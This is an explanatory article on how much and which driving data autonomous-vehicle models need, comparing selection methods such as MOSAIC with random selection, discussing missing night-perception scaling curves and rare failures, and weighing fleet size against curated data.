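After training on 4,000 added clips selected by MOSAIC, the driving model scored 84.3 out of 100 on a combined measure of safe and lawful driving, compared with 80.4 when the clips were selected at random. MOSAIC matched the random result with 18% as many clips. On a smaller dataset that already consisted of difficult scenes, it needed 2,400 clips to match the result of training on all 4,141.

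Not every selection rule helps. Choosing the clips on which the model was least certain gave a score of 73.5, well below random selection. A similar rule worked for object detection in an earlier NVIDIA study, *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection* (Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues, 2020). Choosing 200,000 images on which six detectors disagreed most gave an average precision of 75.3, compared with 73.4 for a random choice. But the chosen images also contained more objects, so the labelled set had 29% more boxes. A developer should therefore compare any selection rule with random selection at equal labelling cost.

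### The missing curves for perception at night

Waymo's model and those of Jeon and colleagues take a list of objects as input, so their curves show little about whether a camera would have detected a pedestrian. The other two studies use sensor data but score the planned path. If a pedestrian stays on the pavement, a model can plan a nearly perfect path without detecting them.

About 9% of NVIDIA's data, or roughly 740 hours of the largest dataset, came from night driving, but the study has no separate curve for night. MOSAIC had a cluster for rain and cloud but none for night.

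*Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025) varied the number of real driving clips used to train a lane detector and scored the detector separately in rain, in fog and at night, with and without generated clips. The generated clips helped most when real data were scarce, with a gain of 6.0% at 2,000 real clips. The experiment was designed to test generated data rather than to measure how much real data is needed, and lane markings are easier to detect than a person in dark clothes.

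The ACDC scores for DeepLabv2 give a rough estimate of b for bad weather and night combined. If the error is 100 minus the score, the results with 100, 200 and 1,600 labelled images fit a power law with b of about 0.06. At that rate, halving the error would take tens of thousands of times more images. Three points from one older network are weak evidence, and DINOv2 did far better without any ACDC labels. Zheng and colleagues leave open how pretraining would change the curve for driving.

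Even a good curve for night would reveal little about the rarest failures. Suppose one in 10,000 pedestrians is of an unusual kind, and a detector misses 50% of these and 1% of the rest, for an overall miss rate of 1.005%. More data would lower the overall rate to 0.502% if it halved both rates, and to 0.505% if it halved only the rate for ordinary pedestrians. In the second case the detector would still miss half of the unusual pedestrians, but no fitted curve is precise enough to distinguish the two cases.

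### Fleet size or selected data

Under these curves, a company that relies on fleet size would see a modest gain from data volume alone. At b = 0.188, a company with 100 times as much data as a rival would have 58% lower error, all else being equal. The rival could close much of that gap with a larger model or a better training method.

Reusing recordings may help too. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) found that, for models that generate driving video, training repeatedly on the same recordings worked about as well as training on new ones. It did not test whether this holds for a few hours of recordings of a rare condition, or for models that drive.

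A large fleet such as Tesla's is more valuable as a source of rare events, because a company cannot select a scene that no car has recorded. But the company still has to find the right recordings.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes how the company combines the two approaches. Software called the Critic looks for poor driving on the road and in simulation, other software labels the relevant recordings, and Waymo retrains its models on them. Waymo also argues that nothing can substitute for miles driven without a human in control. Its scaling study does not test that claim, because it used only recordings of human safety drivers at the wheel. The better argument for driverless miles is that they reveal failures a supervisor might have prevented.

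Selection works best when a developer can identify the condition without relying on the detector. A developer needs only a clock, a map and a weather record to find recordings made at night, in rain or facing a low sun. But to collect cases the detector missed, such as a person lying in the lane, the developer still needs human reviewers, another sensor or staged scenes.
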